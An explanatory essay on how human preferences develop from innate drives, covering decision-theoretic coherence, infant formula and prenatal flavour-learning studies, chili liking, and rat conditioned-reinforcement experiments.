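# How human preferences grow out of innate drives, and whether their change is incoherent

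## What it means for a preference to be innate, acquired or coherent

People's wants change during their lives. A newborn likes sweetness and dislikes pain. An adult may also want money, music, justice or children, and may later stop wanting some of these. Psychologists study how the new wants arise. Economists and philosophers have mostly argued over whether the new wants are really forms of the old ones, and whether someone whose wants keep changing can be one coherent agent. The terms in these arguments tend to shift in meaning, so it helps to apply them to one person's life.

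Marta is an invented example. At 5 she wants sweet milk, cries at needles, spits out her father's coffee and uses coins as counters in a game. At 25 she drinks her coffee black, works long hours for money, and would rather have a flat in the city than her grandmother's house in a village. At 60 she would rather have the house. She has also begun giving to a fund that pays for lawyers for strangers, because she wants the strangers to get justice, and would want this even if she never heard how their cases ended.

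### Preferences and the numbers that stand for them

A preference is a state of wanting one alternative more than another, and it tends to guide choice. Because preferences are always comparative, Marta at 25 may like the village house a good deal and still prefer the flat. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, add that a preference is subjective, meaning that it is somebody's evaluation. "Marta prefers the flat" can therefore be true even if the house is the better home.

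In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, with no reference to mental states. *Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli, 2023) instead treats preferences as mental states that cause choices, mainly because this allows preferences to explain choices. If "Marta prefers the flat" meant only that she picks flats, it could not explain why she picked this one. People also have preferences about things they never get to choose, such as which lottery number comes up. We need the mental definition to explain how Marta's wants grew, because Samuelson's leaves only a history of what she picked.

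A utility function assigns numbers to options, with higher numbers for the options a person prefers. At 25, Marta prefers the flat to the village house and the house to her parents' spare room, so the function could assign them 2, 1 and 0. The numbers 200, 7 and −3 would work just as well, because only the order matters. Theorists use gambles to measure how strongly she prefers one option to another, a method that Frank Ramsey began in the 1920s and that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined. Suppose she is indifferent between getting the house for certain and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the flat and a 30 per cent chance of the spare room. If the flat's utility is set at 1 and the spare room's at 0, the house has a utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

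Economists now start from a person's preferences and use these numbers to represent them, not to measure pleasure. Newcomers usually mistake the numbers for amounts of pleasure, understandably, because earlier economists did mean pleasure by "utility" and thought people preferred whatever gave them more of it. Vilfredo Pareto argued in 1909 that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and that social scientists should use only the order of people's preferences. In the modern sense, Marta can maximise her utility by paying for a stranger's lawyer, whether or not she enjoys it.

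### Innate and acquired incentives

An innate incentive is an outcome that people seek or avoid without having learned to. Sweetness and pain are the standard examples, and they account for a fair part of what Marta does at age 5. An acquired incentive is an outcome that a person was at first indifferent to but has learned to seek or avoid for itself.

An acquired incentive has to be wanted for itself. Marta cared little about coins at 5 and cares a lot about money at 25, but if she wants it only for rent and travel, she has just learned what it buys. Money would be an acquired incentive for her if she still wanted it when it could buy nothing she cared about. Coffee fits the definition awkwardly because she disliked it at 5, so learning had to overcome an aversion before it could produce a liking.

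Garson (2016), in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, draws a closely related distinction between instrumental and ultimate desires. A desire is instrumental if a person has it only because she believes that satisfying it will serve some other desire, and ultimate otherwise. He allows that an instrumental desire can become ultimate, as it would have if Marta had first wanted money for the rent and later wanted it for its own sake. He also allows that ultimate desires may be innate or acquired, though he leaves open whether that division is sensible. An acquired desire therefore need not be superficial, since even one acquired late in life can be ultimate.

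### Learning which ticket wins

Suppose Marta can take one of two lottery tickets and has no reason to favour either. Then she learns the winning number, sees it on the left-hand ticket, and wants that ticket very much. Strohmaier and Messerli, who give this example, observe that she wanted a winning ticket all along and that only her information has changed.

Suppose winning is worth 1 to her and losing 0. A ticket's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability, which here equals the chance of winning. In *Preference Change*, the left ticket has a 0.001 per cent chance of winning at first and a 99.999 per cent chance once she knows the number. Its expected utility therefore rises from 0.00001 to 0.99999, while the utilities of winning and losing stay the same.

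This is a derived change. A derived preference follows from a more fundamental one together with beliefs about the world, and it can change whenever those beliefs do. A fundamental preference does not rest on any other preference the person holds. Strohmaier and Messerli use "resting on" for two relations: a person has one preference because she has the other, and the other justifies it. They expect the two relations to coincide in a well-functioning mind. If asked why she wants the left ticket, Marta will mention the prize. If asked why she wants the prize, she may mention the flat. After enough questions, she will answer that she just likes one thing better than another.

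Which preferences are fundamental varies from person to person. One believer prefers to obey God because she prefers to do good and thinks that God commands it, while another prefers to do good because he prefers to obey God. Both have the same two preferences, so the difference must lie in which preference depends on the other. A preference can also be both fundamental and derived, as when a citizen prefers democracy for its own sake and also because she thinks it curbs corruption.

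News can set off a change in preference without the change being derived. Strohmaier and Messerli give a good example, in which an outgoing person receives a letter about the death of somebody she loved and loses her taste for company. The letter contains information but no argument against company, so it causes the change without justifying it.

Marta's move from a flat to a house could reflect either kind of change. If she learned at 55 that city air was damaging her lungs, her priorities are the same and only her information has changed. If she has learned nothing relevant since she was 25 but has come to like quiet more than company, a fundamental preference has changed. Someone who saw only the move could not tell which had happened. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker went further in 1977 and denied that fundamental tastes change at all.

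### Whether anything is fundamental

The decision theorist Richard Bradley sees no reason to think that people generally have intrinsic preferences, meaning preferences that nothing they could learn would change. He discusses this notion, which he finds in the economist Ken Binmore, in the chapter on rationality in a draft of *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017). He argues that people want wealth, good looks and health, but not if having them would arouse murderous envy or getting them would mean great suffering. Even a preference for chocolate ice cream over strawberry depends on beliefs. Bradley adds that decision theory doesn't need intrinsic preferences. It requires that a person's preferences among actions fit the value they put on the consequences, and they may later revise that value.

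Strohmaier and Messerli partly agree. Their fundamental preferences can change in response to information, as the letter shows, so they do not need Binmore's kind. But they reject the stronger thesis that every preference rests on a further one, because the chain of justification would then either go on forever or return to its starting point. It cannot go on forever, since a brain with finite storage cannot hold infinitely many preferences. A circular chain gives no justification. Suppose someone prefers a career in philosophy to one in finance because she prefers thought to money, and then defends her preference for thought over money by citing the career. She has given no reason for either preference. So the chain must end somewhere, and the way people talk suggests that it does, as when they say that they just like the smell of old books better than Chanel No. 5.

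The point about storage seems right. The point about circles is less secure, because a philosopher who thinks that attitudes can support one another like the strands of a web won't accept that there must be a bottom layer. But the question of whether Marta's wants have changed or only her information has doesn't depend on there being one, because even in a web a change can begin with a want instead of a belief. Bradley himself allows for changes driven by desire.

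### Coherence at one time

Decision theorists test the preferences a person holds at a single moment against a few conditions. A ≻ B means "she prefers A to B", and A ∼ B means "she is indifferent between them".

- Asymmetry: if A ≻ B, then not B ≻ A.
- Transitivity: if A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then A ≻ C; and likewise for ∼.
- Completeness: for any two options, either A ≻ B, or B ≻ A, or A ∼ B.

Asymmetry, completeness and transitivity together guarantee a utility function for any finite list of options. Asymmetry is close to being part of what "prefer" means. Completeness is more doubtful. Marta may have no ranking between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and few people would call her irrational for it. Transitivity of indifference fails for anyone with an ordinary sense of taste. If Marta tries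 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last, she cannot tell any cup from the next and so is indifferent between them, but she can tell the first from the last and may prefer one of the two.

The best-known defence of transitivity for strict preference is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for any swap that gets her a stamp she prefers. She owns A. She pays to get C, pays again to get B, and pays a third time to get A. She is back to her original stamp but has 30 cents less. The argument works only if she will always pay some sum for the next swap, whatever she has already lost, and a critic can deny this.

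Each of these conditions concerns preferences held at a single time. With a subscript for her age, Marta's preferences are flat ≻₂₅ house and house ≻₆₀ flat. She would violate asymmetry only if she held both at the same age, and she never does. Transitivity also applies only to preferences held at the same time. The stamp collector trades over an afternoon, but her preferences are circular at every moment of it, and the argument works only if they stay the same while she trades.

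So Marta at 25 and Marta at 60 can each have orderly preferences that a utility function represents, and no condition on the list connects the two sets of preferences. Heathwood, in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, sees nothing incoherent in the idea that a fully informed person might change her intrinsic preferences. He is clearly right about coherence at a single time.

### What coherence over time would add

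Coherence over time is a further requirement. The plans and choices a person makes at different moments should fit together and not defeat one another. Suppose Marta sells her grandmother's house at 25, moves to a flat, and buys the house back at 60 for three times the price. Each deal suited her preferences at the time. The reversal alone doesn't show that the two deals together were a failure, since she had 35 years in the flat. They look worse if she expected at 25 to want the house back and could have rented it out, and worse still if a dealer foresaw her change of heart and profited from it.

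Attitudes to delay are a clearer example. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff describe a person who prefers one apple today to two apples tomorrow, but also prefers two apples in 51 days to one apple in 50 days. These preferences concern different pairs of options, so they break none of the conditions above. But if she feels the same way about delay when day 50 arrives, she will take the single apple, reversing her earlier preference without having learned anything new.

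The standard economic model rules out this pattern because it multiplies the value of a good by the same factor, d, for each day of delay. If she prefers one apple today to two tomorrow, then 1 > 2d. Multiplying both sides by d⁵⁰ gives d⁵⁰ > 2d⁵¹, so she must also prefer the single apple in the later pair. The reversal is possible if value drops steeply at first and more slowly afterwards, as in the hyperbolic model that psychologists have proposed instead. For example, if the value is the number of apples divided by (1 + 2 × days of delay), one apple today is worth 1 and two tomorrow are worth 2/3, so she prefers the single apple. For the later pair the values are 1/101 and 2/103, so she prefers the two apples.

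Philosophers disagree about how much of this coherence reason requires. A ban on all fundamental change would secure it, but would also fault Marta for the ways she changed as she grew up. John Rawls held that rationality requires impartial concern for every part of one's life, so the timing of a benefit should not matter in itself. Derek Parfit thought of a person as a succession of overlapping selves, more or less closely related by memory, character and interests. On a view like his, it may be as rational for Marta at 25 to discount the wishes she will have at 60 as to discount those of another person.

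### Three claims about pleasure

Innate incentives such as sweetness and pain are obviously linked to how things feel, which can lead people to think that Marta's later wants are also about feeling. People who think this often confuse three claims: that adult wants originate in pleasure and pain, that adults want only pleasure, and that only pleasure is good.

The claim that only pleasure is good, usually called ethical hedonism, is about value, and no experiment on what people want could settle it. Marta might want justice for its own sake and still be wrong to think it worth having for its own sake. Inferring "pleasure is good" from "people desire pleasure" requires an extra premise about how the desired relates to the desirable, and that premise needs a philosophical defence. Feldblyum (2024) offers a defence of this general type in *Classic Hedonism Reconsidered*, where she argues for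 taking hedonism seriously on metaethical grounds and traces its classic form in part to an empiricist theory of knowledge. Hedonists about value have also disagreed about what people want. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill believed that people desire only pleasure, while Henry Sidgwick did not (Sumner 1996).

Psychological hedonism is the thesis that every person ultimately wants only their own pleasure and the absence of their own pain. It concerns what people want now, and the relevant evidence comes from cases in which someone expects to get what they want without the pleasure, or the pleasure without what they want. Would Marta still pay the lawyers if she expected no pleasure from it? In his *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick reports that introspection revealed impulses everywhere in consciousness towards things other than pleasure or relief from pain, some of which conflict with the desire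 for pleasure. A hedonist can reply that Sidgwick did expect pleasure but overlooked it. Garson points to some Parkinson's patients who compulsively want more of the drug L-DOPA although they do not greatly enjoy it and may even know that they don't. He considers this a difficulty for the thesis but not a refutation, since he knew of no well-documented case of a person who strongly wanted something and expected no pleasure from it at all.

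Garson also describes a weaker view that is easy to mistake for psychological hedonism. On this view people can ultimately want many things, but a want lasts only if it is somehow associated with pleasure. A monk who never has sex may desire it all his life because imagining it is pleasant. Marta would really want justice for strangers, but would stop wanting it if neither justice itself nor the thought of it ever pleased her. Testing this view requires evidence about the mechanism that sustains desires. If dopamine signals turned out to produce pleasure and strengthen desires by separate routes, pleasure would not be what keeps the desires going.

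The claim about origins concerns how a want began, and it could be true even if psychological hedonism is false. Marta may have first cared about fairness because her parents praised her for sharing, and still care about it at 60 with no thought of praise. Sidgwick doubted the claim about origins as well. He writes in the *Methods of Ethics* that he can find no evidence for it, and that in children, as far as anyone can observe, the desire for pleasure and impulses towards other things seem to coexist. But watching children cannot show what they would have wanted after a different upbringing. To find that out, researchers have to vary what infants encounter and see what they later accept.

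## Infants who accept bitter formula and adults who enjoy chili

Food is useful for studying such changes because researchers can test what babies like within hours of birth and, with the parents' consent, choose what some of them drink for the next seven months.

### Sweet and bitter at birth

In the early 1970s Jacob Steiner described the faces newborn babies make in response to different tastes. They stick out their tongues and smack their lips for sugar, and gape and wrinkle their foreheads at bitter solutions. They purse their lips at strong sour solutions but don't clearly drink less of them, according to *The Influence of Taste Liking*. Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren soon adapted the test for rats, which also stick out their tongues for sugar and gape at quinine, a bitter drug. Chimpanzees, orangutans, horses and mice make related faces, according to *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus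 accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, a review of the brain systems behind eating. Because these animals react this way without a human upbringing, babies probably inherit the reactions.

How much babies drink matches their facial reactions to tastes. *First Bites*, a review of infant feeding, reports that newborns at the Pennsylvania Hospital drank nearly three times as much sugar solution as water in five minutes. Even fetuses swallow more often when the fluid around them contains something sweet, and less often when it contains something bitter. These responses may involve pleasure and not only reflex, because sugar also relieves pain. A 24 per cent solution eases babies' pain during injections, and it seems to do so through the brain's own opioids, which *The Regulation of Energy Intake in Infancy* also links to liking.

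An innate liking can still change with experience. The Pennsylvania researchers tested 131 of their 151 babies again at six months, and those who had been getting sweetened water since they were newborns drank significantly more of the sugar solution. But the parents had chosen whether to give sweetened water, so the babies who liked sugar most may have been given more of it.

An innate liking may also appear some time after birth. Beauchamp and Mennella (2011), in *Flavor Perception in Human Infants*, think that the liking for salt has an innate component, although it develops only at about four months. Both their review and *Are There Sensitive Periods for Food Acceptance in Infancy?* describe the preference for sweetness and the rejection of bitterness as innate, but the latter describes all other taste preferences as learned. Facial reactions to tastes also stay more or less the same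 into adulthood, according to research cited in *Oral health assessment in a prospective birth cohort study*. So growing older alone probably doesn't explain why so many adults enjoy bitter drinks.

### Seven months of bitter formula

Some babies drink protein hydrolysate formula, in which the milk proteins are already broken down to make them easier to digest. Many of the resulting amino acids taste sour or bitter, and adults who are new to the formula find its smell nauseating. Doctors had noticed that older babies were hard to switch to it. Mennella, Griffin and Beauchamp studied this problem experimentally in *Flavor programming during infancy* (2004).

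They recruited babies whose parents had already decided on formula and randomly assigned them to four groups by the second week of life. There were 53 babies, according to Scientific American's *First Flavors Make Lasting Impression*. For seven months, one group drank Enfamil, an ordinary milk-based formula, and another drank Nutramigen, a hydrolysate. The other two groups drank Nutramigen for three of the seven months, at different times, and Enfamil for the other four.

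After the seven months, the researchers filmed each baby feeding on three separate days, once with Enfamil, once with Nutramigen, and once with Alimentum, a hydrolysate new to all of them. The order varied from baby to baby. The researchers recorded how much the baby drank, how long it fed, what faces it made, and whether its mother thought it accepted the formula. On all four measures, babies who had drunk Nutramigen accepted both hydrolysates better than babies who had not. Babies who had drunk it for seven months showed greater acceptance than those who had drunk it for three. Babies who had never tasted a hydrolysate screwed up their faces.

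Because the groups were assigned at random, fussier babies or more persistent parents can't explain the difference. The mothers' judgments are probably the weakest of the four measures, since a mother who has prepared Nutramigen for months presumably recognises the smell. But the other three measures showed the same pattern.

In another study, infants preferred the brand of hydrolysate they had grown up on to an unfamiliar one, although adults find all the brands unpleasant. Beauchamp and Mennella conclude that babies form a rather precise image of a flavour and enjoy tasting it again. This is compatible with the Alimentum result, because a baby raised on Nutramigen may like Alimentum less than its own brand and still accept it far better than a baby raised on Enfamil does.

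### The first four months

Babies under three or four months readily drink hydrolysate formula the first time they get it, with no sign of rejection on their faces. Babies over five or six months who have never had it strongly reject it. To find out when this change happens, Mennella, Lukasewycz and colleagues randomly assigned babies to six groups that started the formula at different ages and drank it for different lengths of time (*The timing and duration of a sensitive period in human flavor learning*, 2011). Among babies who had it for one month, those who began at 3.5 months rejected it more at first than those who began younger. One month of exposure led to about as much acceptance as three, and seven months led to more than either. Mennella and colleagues place the sensitive period before four months.

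Beauchamp and Mennella expect such windows to close gradually and people to keep learning new flavours all their lives, so it would be a mistake to treat four months as a deadline. *Infant feeding*, a review for the Nordic Nutrition Recommendations 2023, notes that people often cite the trial as a reason to start solid food by four months, and warns against overinterpreting it.

The timing results also change what the 2004 experiment can show. Most of the Nutramigen babies started the formula at an age when babies don't yet dislike it, so the early bottles probably prevented an aversion from forming rather than overcoming one. It is unclear why babies who gape at quinine will drink bitter formula. Perhaps much of what repels older babies is the smell, and newborns have few settled preferences among smells.

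The experiment does not show how the babies learned. Every bottle of Nutramigen also ended a baby's hunger, so the babies may have come to like the flavour because it was familiar or because food always came with it. *You Are What You (First) Eat* describes mice that came to prefer a drink with no nutritional value because researchers were putting sugar directly into their stomachs. Nobody could ethically give a baby the flavour for months without the nourishment, so learning by pairing a signal with a reward is much easier to isolate in rats.

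The effects seem to last, but it is less clear how far they extend across foods. *Flavor experiences during formula feeding are related to preferences during childhood* (2002) describes tests of 4- and 5-year-olds, of whom 50 had drunk hydrolysate as babies, 27 soy formula and 27 milk formula. The hydrolysate children were more likely than the milk children to prefer sour apple juice, but the soy children preferred the bitter juice. According to their mothers, both groups were more likely than the milk children to prefer broccoli. Yet *Early Eating Behaviours and Food Acceptance Revisited* points out that when researchers measured how much broccoli infants ate, those raised on hydrolysate ate no more than the others. *Considering Nature and Nurture in the Etiology and Prevention of Picky Eating* describes a study in which hydrolysate-fed infants did eat more bitter, sour and savoury cereal.

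The strongest sign of lasting attachment comes from people with phenylketonuria, an inherited condition treated partly with a foul-tasting hydrolysate formula. Children and adolescents with the condition preferred their usual formula to a new version that outsiders found more palatable.

### Carrot and kale before birth

Even newborns have some experience of flavour, because what a pregnant woman eats flavours the amniotic fluid. In one randomised trial, babies whose mothers drank carrot juice during the last trimester enjoyed carrot-flavoured cereal at weaning more than babies whose mothers had avoided carrots. Drinking carrot juice during the first three months of breastfeeding had about the same effect. *Obesogenic Programming Effects during Lactation* describes a related trial of breastfeeding, in which a month of exposure to vegetable flavours worked best if it began two weeks after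 birth. The babies did not become more accepting of a flavour they had not tasted before.

A group at Durham University has tried to follow the same children from the womb. For *Flavor learning and memory in utero* (2025), Ustun-Elayan, Blissett and colleagues randomly assigned pregnant women to swallow a 400 mg capsule of powdered kale or carrot about 25 minutes before ultrasound scans at 32 and 36 weeks. In an earlier analysis of such scans, fetuses made more "laughter-faces" after carrot and more "cry-faces" after kale. These are technical labels for combinations of movements. A laughter-face involves raised lip corners or a visible tongue, and a cry-face involves movements such as a lowered brow or stretched lips. After the second scan, the women took their capsule at least four times a week for three weeks, averaging about 14 capsules in total.

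About three weeks after birth, the researchers held damp cotton swabs, either plain or coated in kale or carrot powder, near each baby's nose for 20 seconds at a time. They filmed 32 babies, 14 from the kale group and 18 from the carrot group. An assistant turned the powders grey in the videos so that the coders could not tell them apart. The adjusted rates of each facial expression per minute were as follows:

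| Capsules in pregnancy | Cry-faces to kale | Cry-faces to carrot | Laughter-faces to kale | Laughter-faces to carrot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kale | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| Carrot | 1.32 | about 0 | 0.42 | 1.20 |

Each group responded more favourably to the smell it had been exposed to before birth, and the groups did not differ significantly in their responses to the plain swab. Ustun-Elayan and colleagues regret that they had no group without capsules. This is a problem for their claim that laughter-faces became more frequent between the scans and the test, because babies may smile more anyway as they mature. It matters less for the comparison in the table, because maturing would not make one group favour kale and the other carrot.

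Other weaknesses are harder to address. The sample is tiny, largely because the pandemic kept away many of the 99 women who had agreed to take part. The mothers knew which capsule they had taken, and the babies had already been feeding for about three weeks. The swabs also tested smell, while bitterness is a taste, so a baby who makes a happier face at the smell of kale may still dislike eating it.

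The follow-up at age three is weaker still. Reissland, Einbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Do Human Fetuses Form Long‐Lasting Chemosensory Memories?*, could test only 12 children, six from each group. They estimated that children make about a third as many cry-faces at a smell they were exposed to before birth as at an unfamiliar one (e^−1.152 ≈ 0.32). Kale draws about three times as many cry-faces as carrot (e^1.120 ≈ 3.06), so by this estimate familiar kale draws about as many as unfamiliar carrot. Familiarity had no significant effect on smiles.

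The estimate also assumes that familiarity has the same effect at both ages. It draws on 61 observations from babies and 24 from three-year-olds, so a strong effect in the babies could account for most of it. There is no record of what the children ate in the intervening years, and Reissland and colleagues say they can't tell whether the children remembered the flavor from the womb or whether an early tolerance led them to eat more carrots at home. Durham University says further work would be needed to see whether this affects how many vegetables children eat.

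In a separate study of food preferences, 8- and 9-year-olds whose mothers had eaten garlic during pregnancy showed a stronger preference for garlic-flavoured mashed potato than children without that exposure. But the human research on prenatal flavours is thin. The review *Chemosensory continuity from prenatal to postnatal life in humans* found six relevant studies of infants, five of which relied on the infants' facial expressions.

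### Chili in a Mexican village

Most of these babies acquired a taste before they had a firm dislike. Marta spat out coffee at 5 and drank it black at 25, which looks more like a real reversal. But coffee is an awkward example because it contains caffeine, and Beauchamp and Mennella think the effects of such drugs help explain why people learn to like coffee, tea and beer. They add that nobody knows whether people who come to like bitter vegetables enjoy the bitterness or put up with it for the other flavours.

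Chili is a better test. Its burn comes from capsaicin, which activates a receptor for heat, so the mouth sends a pain signal although nothing is burning it. Rozin and Schiller (1980), in *The nature and acquisition of a preference for chili pepper by humans*, investigated how people come to like this. They studied 395 people in Mexico and the United States, according to Siebert, Lee and Prescott (2022), in *Chili pepper preference development and its impact on dietary intake*, a review of 38 studies. Rozin and Schiller interviewed people about their eating habits and measured the smallest amount of chili they could detect and the largest they could tolerate. They also offered increasingly hot snacks and watched Mexican families at meals.

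The villagers ate chili at least three times a day, and the Americans ate it 2.6 times a week on average. Among the Mexican participants, who were aged 4 to 56, 88 per cent liked it, compared with 68 per cent of the Americans, who were aged 17 to 25. Mexican parents gave their children small amounts at first and gradually increased them, and liking grew between the ages of about 2 and 9. In WNYC's *How Do We Grow To Like The Foods We Once Hated?* (2015), Paul Rozin recalls spending a month in a village of 1,500 people near Oaxaca where everyone over the age of 4 or 5 loved hot chili.

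The village dogs and pigs did not come to prefer chili, though they ate it every day in the leftovers. When Rozin offered some of them a plain cheese cracker and one with hot sauce, none preferred the hot one. He took this as a sign that only people turn an innate aversion into a pleasure. His later work with the chimpanzee specialist Keith Kennel complicates this claim. They tested two domesticated chimpanzees, and their paper, according to Improbable Research's *Some chimps like it [spiced crackers] hot* (2010), was titled "Acquired preferences for piquant foods by chimpanzees". They also reported a few American pets that had come to like hot food. Rats may be another exception, since The Scientist's *Why Do Some People Like Spicy Food?* lists a 1989 paper by Bennett Galef on how social contact lastingly strengthens rats' preference for piquant food. So a few animals can probably acquire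 the taste, and the known cases involve contact with humans or, for rats, with other rats. The village animals still show that daily exposure is not always enough.

### Why people come to like the burn

Rozin's lecture slides, *Chili pepper and reversal of innate aversions*, list possible advantages of chili that are popular explanations for its use: it may kill microbes, hide decay, supply vitamins or cool people by making them sweat. These advantages might explain why a community keeps cooking with chili, but not how a four-year-old comes to enjoy it, because a child is unlikely to notice a benefit such as a lower risk of infection while eating.

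People who eat a lot of chili may feel its burn less, but this desensitisation seems too small and too unreliable to explain why they come to like it. In a study by Lawless and colleagues, chili eaters rated the burn of capsaicin at 5.8 on average and non-eaters rated it at 15.0. *Spicy Personality*, a 2026 paper, also argues that regular exposure dulls the burn by changing the nerves. But Byrnes and Hayes twice found no correlation between how much chili people ate and how strongly they felt the burn, and in another study regular users found the samples hotter than non-users did. In Rozin and Schiller's data, Americans who liked chili had only a slightly higher detection threshold than other Americans, and among Mexicans the threshold rose only weakly with age. Rozin told WNYC that the signal to the brain is the same before and after people come to like chili, which is probably too strong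 a claim given Lawless's results.

Desensitisation also can't explain why people enjoy the burn, though it may well help beginners tolerate it. If the burn faded, people should stop minding chili, but they would have no reason to seek it out. Yet when Rozin and colleagues asked 40 Americans to rate spiced crackers, the burn made the crackers more pleasant during the first minute, and the more people liked chili, the stronger the burn that had this effect.

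In 1968, the psychologist Robert Zajonc proposed that people come to like something just by encountering it repeatedly, an idea called mere exposure. It fits the formula babies well. Exposure can work in adults too. In *A Comparison of Mere-Exposure, Flavor–Flavor and Flavor–Nutrient Learning Strategies*, published in August 2026, adults who ate plain fava beans 12 times came to like them more, while pairing the beans with a flavour or extra nutrients did not help. The group that ate them plain was younger on average, which may have contributed. Stevenson and Yeomans served 12 British participants a spicy meal once a week for five weeks, and the participants found it more pleasant in the last week than in the first, though their ratings fluctuated in between. Rozin and Schiller thought that gradually increasing exposure seemed sufficient for people to acquire the preference. But mere exposure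 only describes how people acquire the taste, not why exposure works or why it failed with the dogs and pigs.

Social reward could be part of the explanation. Children see people they admire eating chili, and 77 per cent of the Mexican mothers thought that friends or siblings put pressure on children to eat it. Among the Americans, 46 per cent of those who liked chili reported early exposure from their parents at home, compared with 6 per cent of those who did not like it. Eating with others might make the burn pleasant by association, or it might just keep people eating chili until something else makes the burn pleasant. Rozin favours the second explanation for smoking, because he thinks social pressure gets people through the terrible early cigarettes. The cases of chimpanzees, pets and rats fit a social explanation better than one that relies on a uniquely human ability. But social approval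 does not by itself explain why people still eat hot sauce when no one is watching.

Rozin's own proposal, benign masochism, is that people enjoy a sensation their body treats as a threat because they know they are safe. Roller coasters and sad films would work the same way. On this view, the burn has to remain unpleasant in some respect, because the enjoyment comes from overruling the body's alarm. Unlike the other explanations, the proposal also predicts that people should like the burn best just below the level they can't stand, as many of the chili likers in the 1980 study did.

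In 2013 Rozin and colleagues extended the idea beyond chili by asking 243 students and 147 people recruited online to rate 29 initially unpleasant experiences from 0 to 100. Spicy food and thrill rides each scored above 50 with 64 per cent of respondents, and sad music with 55 per cent. Many people also liked their body's defensive reactions, such as a pounding heart and watering eyes. The researchers asked part of the online group whether their favourite version of an experience was the most extreme they could bear. For roller coasters, 59 per cent agreed, rising to 82 per cent among people who strongly liked them. For painful massage, only 24 per cent did.

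The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from Americans describing themselves, and the researchers picked the list with their own theory in mind. Liking the burn of chili was not strongly related to liking other kinds of pain. For the theory to explain a four-year-old in Oaxaca, she would also have to notice that her mouth is not really in danger and enjoy the fact, which seems a lot to expect. The most plausible account combines the explanations. Family meals keep the child eating chili, some dulling of the burn makes this bearable, and she learns from repeated harmless meals that the burn is a false alarm. Nobody has settled whether the pleasure then comes from the false alarm, from association with good company and tastier beans, or from both. Rozin, after decades of work on the question, told WNYC that he did not know the answer.

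### New information or a new liking

If the benign masochism explanation is right, someone could argue that the chili eater always enjoyed safe thrills and has only learned that chili is one. She would then be like Marta, who wanted the lottery ticket as soon as she learned the winning number.

The comparison fails because knowing that chili is harmless is not enough to make someone like it. Plenty of adults know this and still hate chili. Rozin knew more about chili than almost anyone, and he says it took him many years of eating it to like it even moderately hot. Learning the winning number, by contrast, changes Marta's preference at once, without any practice. The formula babies are an even clearer case, since it is hard to name a belief from which a three-month-old could have derived a taste for hydrolysed protein. In both cases the person's response to a sensation comes to differ from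 what it was, or from what it would have been. Some changes in preference therefore involve more than new information, though economists who think that tastes never change would look for a constant taste underneath, as they do with the music lover.

The experiments don't count against psychological hedonism. A hedonist can say that the villager ultimately wanted pleasant sensations at 2 and still does at 40, and that only the foods that provide them have changed, so that she now enjoys the burn of chili. Researchers measured acceptance by smiles, ratings and the amount people swallowed, and in every case the food had become pleasant by the time people sought it out.

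## Rats that work for a signal after its food has been spoiled

The babies and the chili eaters came to like a food, but rats can also learn to work for something they never eat. In the usual experiment, a hungry rat repeatedly sees a light just before it gets food. The researcher then stops the food and gives the rat a new lever that only turns on the light, and the rat presses it again and again. Psychologists call the light a conditioned reinforcer, a signal that an animal works for because it used to come with a reward.

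The rat may now want the light for its own sake, or it may want only food and expect the light to bring some, just as Marta may want money only for the rent. Counting lever presses can't tell us which, because the rat would press in either case. Making the food worthless would separate the two. A rat that wants the light only as a means to food should then stop pressing, while a rat for which the light has become an end should carry on.

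### Sugar that makes rats sick

In *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation of the unconditioned stimulus*, Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005) showed rats a cue and followed it with sugar water. Later they gave the rats the sugar water together with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill and puts them off whatever they have just swallowed. Finally they gave the rats a lever that produced only the cue, and the rats still pressed it.

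Burke, Franz and colleagues (2007), in *Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations*, repeated the result with 11 rats and flavoured sugar pellets. After the rats had learned that a cue meant pellets, one group ate the pellets in their home cages for ten minutes and immediately got an injection of lithium chloride. The other group got the same injections but ate the pellets on different days, so they felt just as ill without connecting the illness to the pellets. After two or three sessions, the first group refused to eat the pellets. The researchers then removed the food cup and gave each rat a lever and a chain. One turned on the food cue for one second, and the other turned on a control cue for one second. Over three half-hour sessions the rats worked more for the food cue, and making the pellets repulsive did not significantly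 change this.

The rats learned to use the lever and chain only after the illness, so their work for the cue can't be a habit left over from when they wanted the food. Such habits form when rats press a lever for food for a very long time, and they persist even when the rats no longer want it. With only 11 rats, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of spoiling. But Burke and colleagues found the same pattern in a second experiment, in rats with undamaged brains. Rats with damage to the amygdala, a region involved in learning what cues are worth, worked no harder for the food cue than for the control cue.

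A cue can also attract rats by reminding them of a particular food. Burke and colleagues trained a sound that signalled which flavour of pellet was coming. They always played it with a light that already signalled an equally attractive pellet of another flavour, so the sound gave rats new information only about the flavour. Five rats worked for this sound about as hard as for an ordinary food cue. In a related experiment by the same laboratory, spoiling the pellets completely stopped rats from working for a sound of this kind. Spoiling the food can therefore stop rats from working for one cue but not another. An ordinary cue probably attracts rats both by reminding them of its food and through a value of its own, and only the second attraction survives when the food becomes repulsive.

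### How a cue keeps its value

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a simple rule for how a cue gains value:

V(t+1) = V(t) + α(R − V(t))

V(t) is the value of the cue before a given pairing, R is the value of the food that follows it, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The difference R − V(t) is the prediction error, or how much better the food was than the cue had led the animal to expect. Suppose the food is worth 10, the learning rate is 0.2 and the cue starts at 0. The first three pairings give:

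- 0 + 0.2 × (10 − 0) = 2
- 2 + 0.2 × (10 − 2) = 3.6
- 3.6 + 0.2 × (10 − 3.6) = 4.88

Each pairing closes a fifth of the remaining gap, so after ten pairings the cue's value is about 8.9. If food followed the cue only half the time, its value would settle around 5 instead of 10.

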